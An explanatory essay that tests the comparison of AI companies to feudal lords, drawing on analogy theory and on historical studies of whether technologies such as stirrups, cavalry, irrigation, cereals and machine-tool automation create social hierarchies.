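# Historical analogies for power gained through advanced technology: feudalism and its rivals

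## What a historical analogy compares

Writers who discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the distribution of wealth and authority often compare the companies that build it with earlier holders of power, such as feudal lords, colonial trading companies, landowners who fenced off common land, and states that depend on oil revenue. The feudal comparison is the most common and the most disputed. It holds, roughly, that a few owners of AI and digital platforms now have power over everyone else, as lords once had over the people on their land. An older question among historians underlies this comparison, namely whether new tools tend to create new ruling groups or strengthen existing ones.

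In a recent version, *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin compares the owners of large technology companies to the rebellious English barons who made King John accept Magna Carta, a charter limiting his power over them, at Runnymede in 1215. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had dined with the heads of such companies, and the press described the businessmen as paying homage to the politicians. Kotkin argues that the press had this backwards, and that elected leaders in the democratic West are in King John's position.

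Much of Kotkin's evidence for the comparison concerns size. He writes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. This is weak support, because a company's market value and a country's yearly output measure different things. Nor was greater wealth the reason King John's barons won. They had armed men and had taken London, and the king could hardly raise money or fight without them. The comparison therefore holds only if a modern government depends on the companies for something it can neither get elsewhere nor seize, and the companies are able to withhold it.

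### Source, target and relation

Philosophers call the known case in an analogy the source and the case it should illuminate the target. Kotkin's source is England in 1215, and his target is the Western state and its technology companies in 2026. A reader matches the barons with the companies' owners and the king with the president, and infers that the president, like the king, gives way to people nominally beneath him. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) treats analogy as a likeness of relations, which can hold between things that have nothing else in common. Kotkin's analogy can therefore hold even though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, unlike a baron, has no castle, but it would face a serious objection if a president could break up Meta at will.

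An article on the History News Network distinguishes historical analogies from plain comparisons. A historian can compare two pandemics a century apart directly because they are the same kind of event. An analogy links different kinds of events, which makes it looser and easier to dispute. Likening AI companies to feudal lords is an analogy in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as starting from known similarities between a source and a target. The source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or one like it. In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way that other planets might be inhabited, since like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

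Mary Hesse, the British philosopher of science who wrote the classic modern account in the 1960s, put such arguments into a table with a column for each case. The rows show the likenesses between the cases, and each column shows the connections within one case, including what causes what. Reid's argument looks stronger on likenesses than on causes, because he had little idea which of the shared features, if any, helps to produce life. Hesse wanted the shared features to be causally linked, in the source, to the feature that the arguer infers in the target. She rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to that link. Suppose someone argues that sellers on platforms will stay as poor as peasants did, because platforms live on fees as lords lived on dues. If dues stayed high because peasants could not leave, the argument holds only if sellers cannot leave either.

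Hesse also sorted the points of comparison into known likenesses, known differences and points that nobody has yet checked. She called them the positive, negative and neutral analogy, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, but only balls have colours. A physicist has to find out whether the two present the same cross-section in a collision, and the comparison is useful because it suggests checking. Niels Bohr's model of the atom did well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the unchecked points turned out to be differences once physicists applied the model to atoms with more than one electron.

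A long list of likenesses is not enough to justify an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is the same length as", said of lines, share the same logical properties, yet nobody would infer from the habits of swans that equal lines gather in flocks. The philosopher John Norton, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that no general rule justifies arguments from analogy and that each one must rest on facts about its target, the case it draws a conclusion about. If Norton is right, more medieval history can make the feudal comparison more precise, but only facts about AI companies, their customers and the governments over them can prove it.

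Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning is a good model for historical analogies. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He knew that pointed metal attracts electricity, but nobody knew whether it also attracts lightning, so he proposed an experiment to find out.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an analogy is ever evidence in itself. Hesse thought that a similarity in observable features could make a conclusion more probable. Paul Bartha replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we already know the facts behind the similarity, so pointing it out adds no new information. In his view, an analogy can at most show that an idea is worth considering. Bartha's view seems safer for historical comparisons, if only because writers can choose the past case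 after they have made up their minds about the present.

### Describing, explaining, predicting, mobilising

People use historical comparisons for at least four purposes, and a comparison that works well for one can work badly for another. Kotkin's comparison to barons mainly describes a pattern in who defers to whom.

The Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2026), in *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (a Czech-language essay on AI and "the illusion of productivity"), uses feudalism as an explanation. He is the best-known advocate of technofeudalism, the thesis that owners of digital platforms now take their share by means closer to lordship than to market competition. He argues that Amazon only looks like a market, since a single algorithm decides which buyer meets which seller. He expects more markets to become fiefs as AI spreads through such platforms,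 with the sellers' profits going to the platform's owner. From this explanation, he predicts that AI will complete far more tasks per hour of human labour, yet ordinary firms' rate of profit will fall sharply and total wages will fall to very low levels.

Jim Hightower (2026) uses "feudalism" to mobilise people in *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism*. His column is about communities fighting data centres that take farmland, water and electricity, and it warns of "feudal, fascist, technocratic" rule by billionaires. The description is muddled, because a fascist state centralises power, while feudalism kept it scattered among lords. That may not matter to a campaigner, because a rallying cry works if people turn up and then demand something that would help.

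Readers can accept one use of an analogy and reject another. The historian Andrea Komlosy (2026) reviewed the German edition of Varoufakis's book in *Rezension*, under a headline that described it as a strong diagnosis with the wrong concept. One can accept that platforms have the hold over sellers that Varoufakis describes and still deny that feudalism explains it. His prediction could also fail independently. He is gloomy about the West, where AI agents go mainly into services, but allows that in China, where companies combine AI with robots, output and perhaps net revenue may rise for a while. That difference comes from where companies use the technology, which the comparison with the Middle Ages does not address.

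The sciences have clearer examples of the same split. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by running water through pipes, because the two obey similar equations even though water is nothing like steel. The opposite happened when some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks to make sense of the light that atoms give off. The idea organised their research for years, but quantum theory then supplied an entirely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third, worse possibility, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched and researchers begin to construct data that fit it. This is a danger with a word as popular as feudalism.

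### Likenesses and differences on paper

Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to slow down officials who jump from a remembered event to a decision. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) describes their main method. Officials first sort the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. When somebody offers a parallel, they list the similarities and differences between then and now before asking what to do. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's one-page version, which is to write the analogy at the top, draw a line down the middle, list similarities on one side and differences on the other, and consult a historian if either list has fewer than three entries.

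The same historical event can be a good analogy for one situation and a bad one for another. Neustadt and May's favourite success was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers raised several parallels and dropped those that taught them little, such as the Suez crisis of 1956. They kept the comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against striking at once. The comparison was moral and did not help predict what Moscow would do. President Bush also invoked Pearl Harbor after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Belfer Center manifesto counts that among the amateur analogies of the period.

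None of this tests the method. Neustadt and May wrote it down a quarter of a century after the crisis, and Donato himself warns against crediting the peaceful outcome to the use of history. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported President Truman's initial decision to send troops to Korea in 1950 but faulted him for drawing false analogies from the past. A decision can be sound even when the comparison behind it is bad. Similarly, refuting the feudal comparison would not show that AI companies are harmless.

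May's sheet for the barons at Runnymede, with a third column for Hesse's unchecked points, might look like this:

| Similar | Different | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|
| A small group holds what the ruler wants: soldiers and money then, AI and computing now | The barons had armed followers; the companies have no armies | Could a government replace or take over an AI company that refused it? |
| The group wants limits on a strong executive | The barons held their land from the king; shareholders own the companies under general law | Would the companies act together against a government? |
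| Its members are also one another's rivals | John inherited his crown; presidents and prime ministers face elections | Can the companies' own staff restrain the owners? |

The last entry comes from Kotkin, who cites the former head of a San Francisco Bay Area business group as saying that chief executives fear their employees. Kotkin also remarks that no modern Magna Carta is in prospect, as if one would be a remedy. But the barons forced the king to grant Magna Carta largely for their own protection, so if the owners are the barons, its modern equivalent would be a charter protecting AI companies from the president.

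Neustadt and May also suggested asking what new evidence would change your mind. For Kotkin's claim, that evidence would be in the third column. If a government ordered a leading AI company to do something costly against its will, and the company complied, that would count heavily against his claim.

### Hierarchy, power, rent and the AI supply chain

Power is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, or to take from them what they would otherwise keep. Much of it depends on what a person or firm would lose by leaving. A café owner can tell a waiter to work on Sunday, but the waiter can refuse more easily if three other cafés in the street are hiring.

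Power can be brief; a doorman's power over the queue ends when the club closes. A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups in which those above can command or take from those below. If older pupils at a boarding school may send younger ones on errands, that ranking remains even though the pupils change every year. Wealth alone does not make a hierarchy, because a lottery winner is richer than the neighbours but cannot order them about.

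Economic rent is the income from controlling access to something scarce, minus what is needed to bring it into use. Suppose a farmer owns the only field beside a football ground. Opening it for parking costs £3 a car, including the farmer's time and the lost grazing, and on match days the farmer charges £20. The other £17 is economic rent. The monthly rent on a flat is different, since part of it pays for the building and its upkeep. The farmer makes good money but does not rule the drivers, who can take the bus. Varoufakis, in Komlosy's summary, counts the platform owners as feudal lords because they draw rents. Whether drawing rent is enough to make anyone a lord is one of the main points in dispute.

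AI reaches the public through a chain of businesses. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the specialised chips that do the calculations, and even fewer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can manufacture the most advanced ones. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models, use their own data centres or rent capacity in others. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by training it on huge quantities of text and other data. Some developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others keep the parameters secret and sell access to the model.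 People use the models through platforms such as search engines, online shops, phone systems and office software, and give money, attention or data in return. One company can do several of these things. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and owns a search engine.

Writers who call AI feudal often mean different links in the chain. Hightower is angry about data centres and the land under them. Varoufakis means the platform and the sellers who depend on it. Kotkin looks at the owners of the whole chain and their dealings with the state. The comparison would hold at one link and fail at the next if sellers could not leave a platform but a model developer's customers switched every month.

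Whether new technology creates hierarchies or reproduces existing ones is a separate question from which past order, if any, AI power resembles. Kotkin and Varoufakis both call the result feudal, but they disagree about whether the technology is changing who rules. Kotkin expects the big technology companies, which already own much of the AI business, to remain on top even after the stock bubble bursts. Varoufakis thinks AI strengthens a new kind of owner at the expense of the old capitalists.

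## The case that technology creates hierarchies

Kotkin and Varoufakis disagree about whether AI changes who rules, and historians had a similar argument long before computers. Technological determinism is the view that a society's tools largely determine its social order. Its best-known statement comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

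Readers still dispute how literally Marx meant this sentence. The surrounding lines partly support a literal reading. He writes that when people acquire new productive forces, meaning whatever they produce with, they change how they earn a living and therefore all their social relations. He later writes that a change in productive forces "necessarily" alters the relations of production, meaning who works for whom and who keeps the product.

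Other lines in the same chapter seem to conflict with this. Marx criticised the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon for treating economic categories as timeless ideas, and argued that people make their social relations just as they make linen. He also called the revolutionary class the greatest productive power. If an organised working class counts as a productive force, then "productive forces shape society" is no longer a claim about machinery. He also explained the end of feudalism by a struggle between classes, which would explain little if the mill had already determined the outcome. The history of milling also fits the slogan poorly, since people ground grain by hand for thousands of years before there were feudal lords, and the profits of medieval milling depended on who had the right to own a mill. Marx probably thought that techniques limit which social orders can last, and that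 conflict determines when one replaces another.

The strongest form of technological determinism holds that a new tool changes the resources a social arrangement requires or who wins a fight, and that only a few arrangements work well with it. This argument does not depend on the mill in particular. On this view, communities that keep other arrangements lose land, people or trade to those that adapt, so the resulting hierarchy can spread even if nobody wants it. To prove this for a particular tool, a historian has to show that the tool came before the hierarchy and made a real difference to production or war. Societies that had the tool should also have ended up with similar social orders.

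### The stirrup

The American historian Lynn White Jr. offered what looked like a perfect case in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). As Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White believed that in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the potential of the stirrup, which others had overlooked. A rider braced in stirrups can hit much harder with a lance because the horse's weight goes into the blow. White argued that this made a new kind of mounted attack possible, and that the Franks switched from armies mainly of foot soldiers to armies mainly of cavalry.

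Cavalry was expensive. Warhorses needed feed, and their riders needed weapons, armour and years of practice, so they could not also farm full-time. Martel had no large treasury or civil service to pay them, so he gave them land as fiefs in return for service and an oath of loyalty. Over the next two generations, his successors spread the practice across much of Europe, creating the hierarchy of lords and vassals that people call feudalism, though many medievalists now distrust the term.

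Readers liked this argument because each step gives somebody a reason to take the next, and together the steps explain why a small armed class came to stand above the peasants: fighting had become too expensive for ordinary free men.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton answered White within a year, in a review article whose title began with "Technical Determinism". Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Hilton with White's similar argument about the plough. Sawyer objected to White's last and longest step, from a piece of riding equipment to a whole social order. Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach did more damage to White's case in 1970, when each published extensive evidence from the original sources. Bachrach went through White's points one at a time, including the claim that Martel had built an army of shock cavalry and granted land to support it. Hemming reports that by 1992 the military historian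 Kelly DeVries could find no historian who had defended White.

The dates are the worst problem for White's argument. Matthew Bennett wrote in 1995 that pictures show no stirrups in use in western Europe until at least a century after the cavalry that supposedly depended on them. Martel's Franks won their most famous battle, near Poitiers in 732, on foot. Philippe Contamine pointed out that Norman and French horsemen were still throwing their lances or stabbing overarm with them in the late eleventh century, more than three hundred years after the new style of fighting had supposedly remade society. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but fought the Normans without them at Hastings in 1066, which fits White's own remark that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it.

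Even the mechanical argument for the stirrup turned out to be weak. Peter Connolly reconstructed the Roman cavalry saddle, whose four horns grip the rider, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert horsewoman, tried one on her own horse. They showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. When Alan Williams and two colleagues measured lance blows in 2016, stirrups added less than 30% to the force, while fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target.

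One part of White's argument still holds despite these objections. Horses, armour and training cost a great deal with or without stirrups, and a ruler short of cash may well pay warriors in land. This argument depends on the cost of fighting and a weak treasury, not on the stirrup. Even so, Hemming quotes the 2021 edition of a respected undergraduate textbook that still presents the stirrup as the reason for a new class of full-time fighters.

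### Iron and horses

White studied one region over a few decades. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question about 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They took their data from Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies. The regions include places where large societies arose early, late, and at times in between.

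They tried to explain three features of a society. The first was its scale, which combines its population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. The second was its hierarchy, measured as the average number of levels in its army, administration and network of settlements. The third was how specialised its government was, measured by counting how many of eleven features it had, such as full-time judges and examinations for officials. They tested 17 possible causes representing rival theories, including irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, grain farming, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing.

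For each region, Turchin and colleagues predicted a society's score in one century from its earlier scores and from the possible causes a century before. They tested every combination of causes, more than 100,000, and penalised those that used many causes to gain a little accuracy. It is easier to argue that weapons caused states to grow if cavalry regularly arrives before larger states do, and larger states do not help to predict new weapons.

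That is roughly what they found. The joint spread of iron and mounted warfare had the strongest effect on all three outcomes. The range of other military equipment, the productivity of farming and the length of time since people had begun to farm also helped. The other candidates, including irrigation, grain and class divisions, had no consistent effect. For scale, the best equation was:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Farm yield + 0.00002 × Years of farming + 0.16 × Iron and cavalry

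Scale is logarithmic, so 6 means a population of about a million and 7 means ten million. "Iron and cavalry" is 0 for a society with neither and 2 for one with both. Acquiring both therefore adds 0.32 within a century, which makes the society about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. Most of that gain carries over into the next century, when another 0.32 is added, and growth continues until the negative squared term stops it at a new level. This fits the historical record, in which the first enormous empires in each major part of Eurasia appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

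The history of mounted warfare is the best evidence determinists have. Turchin and colleagues argue that large states cannot have caused its invention, because people without states invented it on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas. In their explanation, as war became deadlier, badly organised societies were destroyed or absorbed, and large, centralised ones survived. On a smaller scale, the Comanche became the dominant power on the southern plains in the eighteenth century, after Spanish horses reached the Great Plains. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I united the islands under his rule soon after he obtained Western weapons.

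The evidence has limits, most of which Turchin and colleagues state themselves. Their models account for about 90% of the variation in the outcomes, but much of that is because a society usually resembles itself a century earlier. Without the terms for a society's own past, the figure is between 58% and 71%. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that the data cannot separate their effects. An unrecorded third factor may have caused both the weapons and the states. Farming seems necessary for large states, but it was not enough. Of the world regions where farming was common before 500 BCE, 23% had produced no large state by 1500 CE, and where large states did arise, the usual delay was about two thousand years.

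This result is also hard to reconcile with White's. Turchin and colleagues argue that horses led to huge empires with long chains of command, while White argues that they led to an order in which a king with little central government handed land to his warriors. Heavy cavalry was the main branch of armies across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa from about 550 to 1400, under emperors with paid officials as well as under kings with vassals. The horse may have raised the stakes of war everywhere, but it does not seem to have determined who would rule or how they would pay for war.

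### Water and despots

The finding on irrigation counts against another famous determinist argument, the historian Karl August Wittfogel's claim in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation works produced despotic government in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China, Mexico and the Andes. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012) summarises the reasoning. Farmers in a dry country need dams and canals that no village can build alone. Somebody has to assemble and direct a large workforce, then keep the system in repair. Whoever does so controls the water, and can take far more from the farmers without fearing a revolt than a European king could. Wittfogel limited the claim to large shared systems. He thought irrigation did not have the same effect in Japan, where the terrain made coordination unnecessary or impossible.

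Anthropologists and archaeologists soon found that in many places states were older than large irrigation works by centuries or even millennia, so the works cannot have created those states. J. G. Manning, a historian of ancient Egypt, disputes Wittfogel's most famous example. He argues that local people, not the pharaoh, managed Egypt's irrigation, so running it cannot be what made the pharaoh a despot.

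Bentzen and colleagues reply that Egyptian officials could estimate the coming harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes accordingly. They could then leave the daily work to local landlords, because a landlord who delivered too little could not blame a bad year. On this view, local management shows how secure the central government was. This may be true, but it gives up a good part of Wittfogel's theory, because the ruler's power now comes from knowing how much farmers have grown rather than from organising the work.

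In the published version of the same study, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) ask whether irrigation has influenced how countries are governed today. Counting canals would mislead, because autocrats may be better at building them, so they used geography and climate to estimate where irrigation would have been most worthwhile. In the 2012 version, the measure is the share of a country's farmable land on which irrigation would more than double the yield. Egypt scores 1, Jordan 0.54 and the United Kingdom 0. They compared this measure with a standard 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy.

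Countries whose farming depended on irrigation scored about six points lower on democracy than countries that relied on rain, which is a large gap. By the estimates in the earlier version of the study, Algeria would have been about as democratic as Turkey in 2010 without its history of irrigation. The effect was considerably larger among the 60 countries that Europeans never colonised than among 94 former colonies, which suggests that colonial rule could partly undo the effect of irrigation.

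Bentzen and colleagues argue that irrigation hindered democracy through ownership, not by making people submissive. In dry areas, rich families could monopolise the water and the land it reached, which later gave them both the means and the motive to resist democracy. Irrigation also predicts unequal landholding in their data. They quote a geographer who saw the process in Persia in the 1920s. A wealthy family would buy a stretch of desert and pay for a water system, and hundreds of tenants would come to live beside it. With nowhere else to get water, the tenants soon fell into something close to slavery. This fits the feudal comparison better than anything in Wittfogel, because the power belongs to private owners and depends on how much the tenants would lose by leaving.

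I would not lean too hard on the six points, since the geographical measure is only loosely related to real irrigation.

The correlation between the two was 0.31 across 312 premodern societies with intensive farming. This result does not contradict the null finding of Turchin and colleagues, because irrigation may help determine who owns the fields even if it does not enlarge a state or add ranks to its army.

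### The grain farmer and the cassava farmer

Economists call a product appropriable if someone who did not make it can easily see it, store it, and seize or tax it. Egyptian crops were appropriable partly because the tax official could tell in advance what a field would yield. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that hierarchies arose where people came to depend on appropriable food, above all cereals. They argue against a theory, going back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, that farming raised output above what farmers needed and the surplus fed rulers.

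Suppose two farmers each grow 100 baskets of food a year, and each family eats 90. The same tax collector visits both and demands 20 baskets for a capital ten days' walk away.

The first farmer grows grain. It all ripens at once, so the family must harvest it within a few weeks and store it to eat until the next harvest. The collector arrives just after the harvest and counts 100 baskets in the granary. The collector loads 20 onto donkeys, and the grain is still good when it reaches the capital.

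The second farmer grows cassava, a root that keeps in the ground and that people can dig up at any time of year. The collector finds two baskets in the house, and the rest of the crop is still in the ground. He could make the farmer dig up 18 more baskets, but the roots are about 70% water, so they are heavy to carry, and they would rot on the way. He leaves with next to nothing. The two farms are equally productive and have the same surplus of 10 baskets, yet only the grain farmer supports a ruler, and that would still be true if the cassava harvest doubled.

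A collector can tax grain farmers who have no surplus. If a family grew 90 baskets and ate 90, the collector could still take 20, and some of the family would starve or leave. With fewer people on the same land, each remaining farmer would produce more, until the smaller population grew more than it ate and the difference went to the capital. Mayshar and colleagues therefore argue that taxation creates the surplus, whereas the older theory holds that the surplus gives rise to taxation.

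Farmers can also respond to a grain tax by switching crops. A grain farmer who pays 20 baskets out of 100 keeps 80, so cassava becomes the better crop once it yields more than 80. In Mayshar and colleagues' formal model, a state can survive only where cereals outperform roots by enough to make up for the tax. Granaries also attract bandits, which gives farmers a reason to want protection. Even a selfish ruler leaves the farmers in the model better off than bandits do, because the ruler commits to a tax rate and keeps the bandits away.

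Mayshar and colleagues first tested the theory with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's 1967 collection of data on more than 1,200 societies. It grades political hierarchy in five steps, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Comparing hierarchy with the crops people grew would not show which caused which, since rulers might force people to plant grain. The researchers therefore used the number of calories that local soil and climate allow from cereals, minus the number they allow from roots. Rulers do not choose the climate, so differences in hierarchy that follow this gap are more likely to be effects of the crop.

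By this method, relying on cereals raised a society's level of hierarchy by a little more than one step, for example from no authority above the community to a small chiefdom. Land productivity made no clear difference after accounting for cereals. The same pattern appears in other data, including a natural experiment after 1492, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions and changed which ones did best in each place. Hierarchy again increased with the advantage of cereals over roots, not with the overall productivity of the land.

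Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reran the *Ethnographic Atlas* analysis in a replication with the same main title, *The Origin of the State*. With the original data and code, they got almost identical numbers, but the result weakened when they made other reasonable choices. Capping the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage halved the main estimate, which was then no longer statistically significant. More seriously, the original comparison had grouped non-farming societies with root farmers. When Cook and colleagues compared only cereal growers with root growers, the difference in hierarchy was no longer significant. If cereals made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate that large more than a third of the time. In that comparison, societies that depended more on farming did tend to have more hierarchy, whatever the crop.

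This weakens the claim that cereals in particular mattered, but only in one of several datasets. Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the Atlantic crop exchange or the archaeological evidence. However, Turchin and colleagues included grain among their 17 candidate factors and found no significant effect. Appropriability explains very well why a tax collector prefers grain, but the evidence that it explains the rise of states is only suggestive.

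The idea does apply to other products, however, if we consider how easily someone can meter a technology rather than how much it produces. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count every request and charge for it, as the collector counted baskets, but it cannot do so when other people run copies of an open-weight model on their own computers.

### When the river moved

If states grew out of taking, they should have formed where there was most to take. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) tested this in southern Iraq, the home of the first states. The plain is too dry for farming without river water, and around 2850 BCE a river there burst its banks and changed course. Such shifts took only weeks, and they were caused by heavy rain far upstream, in what are now Turkey and Syria, rather than by anything the farmers had done.

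Land on the abandoned stretch was worthless without water, and the canals needed to bring water back were too long for one extended family to dig. A ruler looking for something to tax would have gone elsewhere, but farmers who needed someone to coordinate several families would have had the most reason to set up a government there.

Allen and colleagues divided the plain into squares of five by five kilometres and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares beside the old riverbed with squares whose water supply had not changed, before and after the river shifted. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 6%. These were new states rather than expansions of existing ones. The chance that a canal watered the square rose by 12 points. In the nearest city, clay tablets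 became twice as likely to record tribute, meaning payments in kind to the government.

The tablets also suggest how these governments worked. The head of a state, the *lugal*, led a leading family group. He could not enforce his authority on individuals directly, and worked through the heads of the other groups, who made sure their own people did the digging and paid the tribute. Allen and colleagues conclude that the first governments in Iraq were cooperative, and that their results are inconsistent with Marxist theories that government originated in coercion.

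This case fits technological determinism poorly. A natural change started the process, and a new political organisation seems more likely to have made the technology, long canals, possible than to have resulted from it. The data cannot quite settle which came first, though, because the archaeological periods average 240 years, and a canal and a state could both have appeared within one of them. The effect was also confined to places that were already fairly densely populated. Elsewhere, people seem to have preferred moving away or living as herders to having a government.

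Allen and colleagues admit that a government formed through cooperation may later repress people or extract from them, using the power of enforcement it needs to coordinate anyone. A canal makes this easier than a river does because, as Bentzen and colleagues point out, a few guards near the source can control everyone's water. The families who agreed to dig canals may thus have given later rulers or landowners a means of controlling their descendants. Still, when Allen and colleagues extended their data to 1950 CE, they found that public works remained more common where rivers had moved away, so governments in Iraq continued to provide something in return.

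### What the studies count

One group's lasting power over another is hard to detect in ruins, so most of these studies measure something related. Turchin and colleagues, for example, count the levels in a chain of command. A plantation with an owner, two overseers and two hundred enslaved workers has three levels, and a national postal service may have eight, but the plantation is more unequal. Their evidence that cavalry led to larger states with more levels therefore does not show that it made peasants poorer or less free. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* describes large groups, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality as things that often coincide, though not completely.

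Two of the studies address inequality more directly. Bentzen and colleagues report figures on landholding, and Mayshar and colleagues found heavier taxes in cereal-growing societies, within the smaller group that had records of the tax burden. In both studies, the important factor is whether someone can control or seize what people live on.

Critics have also objected to the way researchers turn past societies into numbers. In 1962 the anthropologist Elman Service sorted societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* notes that this scheme was widely criticized for forcing a huge variety of societies into four categories. Cook and colleagues point out that the usual statistics treat the five steps of the *Ethnographic Atlas* as equally large, as if the distance from a village to a small chiefdom were the same as from a state to a large state.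 Most of the descriptions in the *Atlas* also date from the early twentieth century, thousands of years after the events that Mayshar and colleagues want to explain.

Seshat also has gaps. For weapons and armour, its researchers enter a 1 if there is evidence that a society used an item and a 0 if there is none, so heavily excavated regions may look better armed than others. In 2021, members of the Seshat project retracted a paper in *Nature* on the history of moralising gods after critics showed that it had treated missing information as proof of absence. Where other data were missing, Turchin and colleagues filled in estimated values many times and checked how much the results varied. They call their findings tentative and want far more data from Africa and the Americas.

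There is also little independent work to check the results against. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of statistical and mathematical research on history, lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use Seshat.

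## How historians explain technology's part in social control

The studies of grain, cavalry and irrigation follow whole societies over centuries, so they rarely show anyone choosing one tool over another. Historians of the industrial age can often document such choices, because companies and governments kept their budgets, letters and sales brochures, and some of the engineers gave interviews. Most of these historians reject simple technological determinism, but they disagree about what should replace it.

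One tradition holds that people who already have power get engineers to build the tools that will keep them in charge. A rival tradition holds that new ways of recording and watching people create a kind of power that nobody had before. A king with a list of all his subjects can do things that his grandfather, on the same throne, could not. If powerful people mostly pick tools that suit them, we should ask who pays for AI systems and what those buyers order. If recording itself creates power, AI may strengthen anyone who uses it to sort people, including newcomers.

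### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble gave the best-known account in the tradition that explains technology by starting from the people in charge, in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979). Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists controlled them with cranks and levers, judging the cut by eye, ear and touch. Engineers wanted to automate these machines but keep them versatile, because workshops used them to make small batches of many different parts.

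By 1947, General Electric (GE), a smaller firm called Gisholt and a few others had a way to automate machine tools, known as record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The alternative, numerical control, didn't need a machinist to make the first part. A programmer turned the engineer's drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first such machine in 1952.

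Numerical control won out over record-playback so completely that small firms never saw the latter. Gisholt's new owner, a leading maker of numerical controls, shelved Gisholt's record-playback system. GE stopped mentioning record-playback in its brochures, although its machines could still do it.

Military money explains much of this. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, only one machine-tool company had invested its own money in the idea. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy more than 100 of the machines for its contractors' factories and to pay for installation, maintenance and training. At the time, the only complete machine was in a laboratory at MIT. The Air Force also pushed its suppliers to adopt a programming language called APT, which could guide a cutter along five axes but needed large computers and mathematically trained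 programmers. Firms that could not afford APT lost the chance of military work, and Noble argues that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

Noble also thinks managers wanted control of the shop floor. Machinists who set the speed of their machines could hold down output, a practice called pacing, to protect their piece rates and jobs. GE's engineers began the automation project soon after the machinist-led strike of 1946, the biggest in the company's history. One person who saw record-playback demonstrated asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had helped develop both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds, cuts and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, and asked, "Why shouldn't we have it?"

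Practical advantages may partly explain why numerical control was chosen over record-playback. Noble argues convincingly that accuracy was not one of them, because both systems could reproduce a part to within a thousandth of an inch, a limit set by the machine and not by the signals. But he concedes that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, which need cutting along four or five axes, and that numerical control promised larger savings on the fixtures and templates that hold and guide the work. Those reasons were probably enough for the Air Force. They explain less well why manufacturers also dropped record-playback for ordinary workshops, which rarely make such complex parts.

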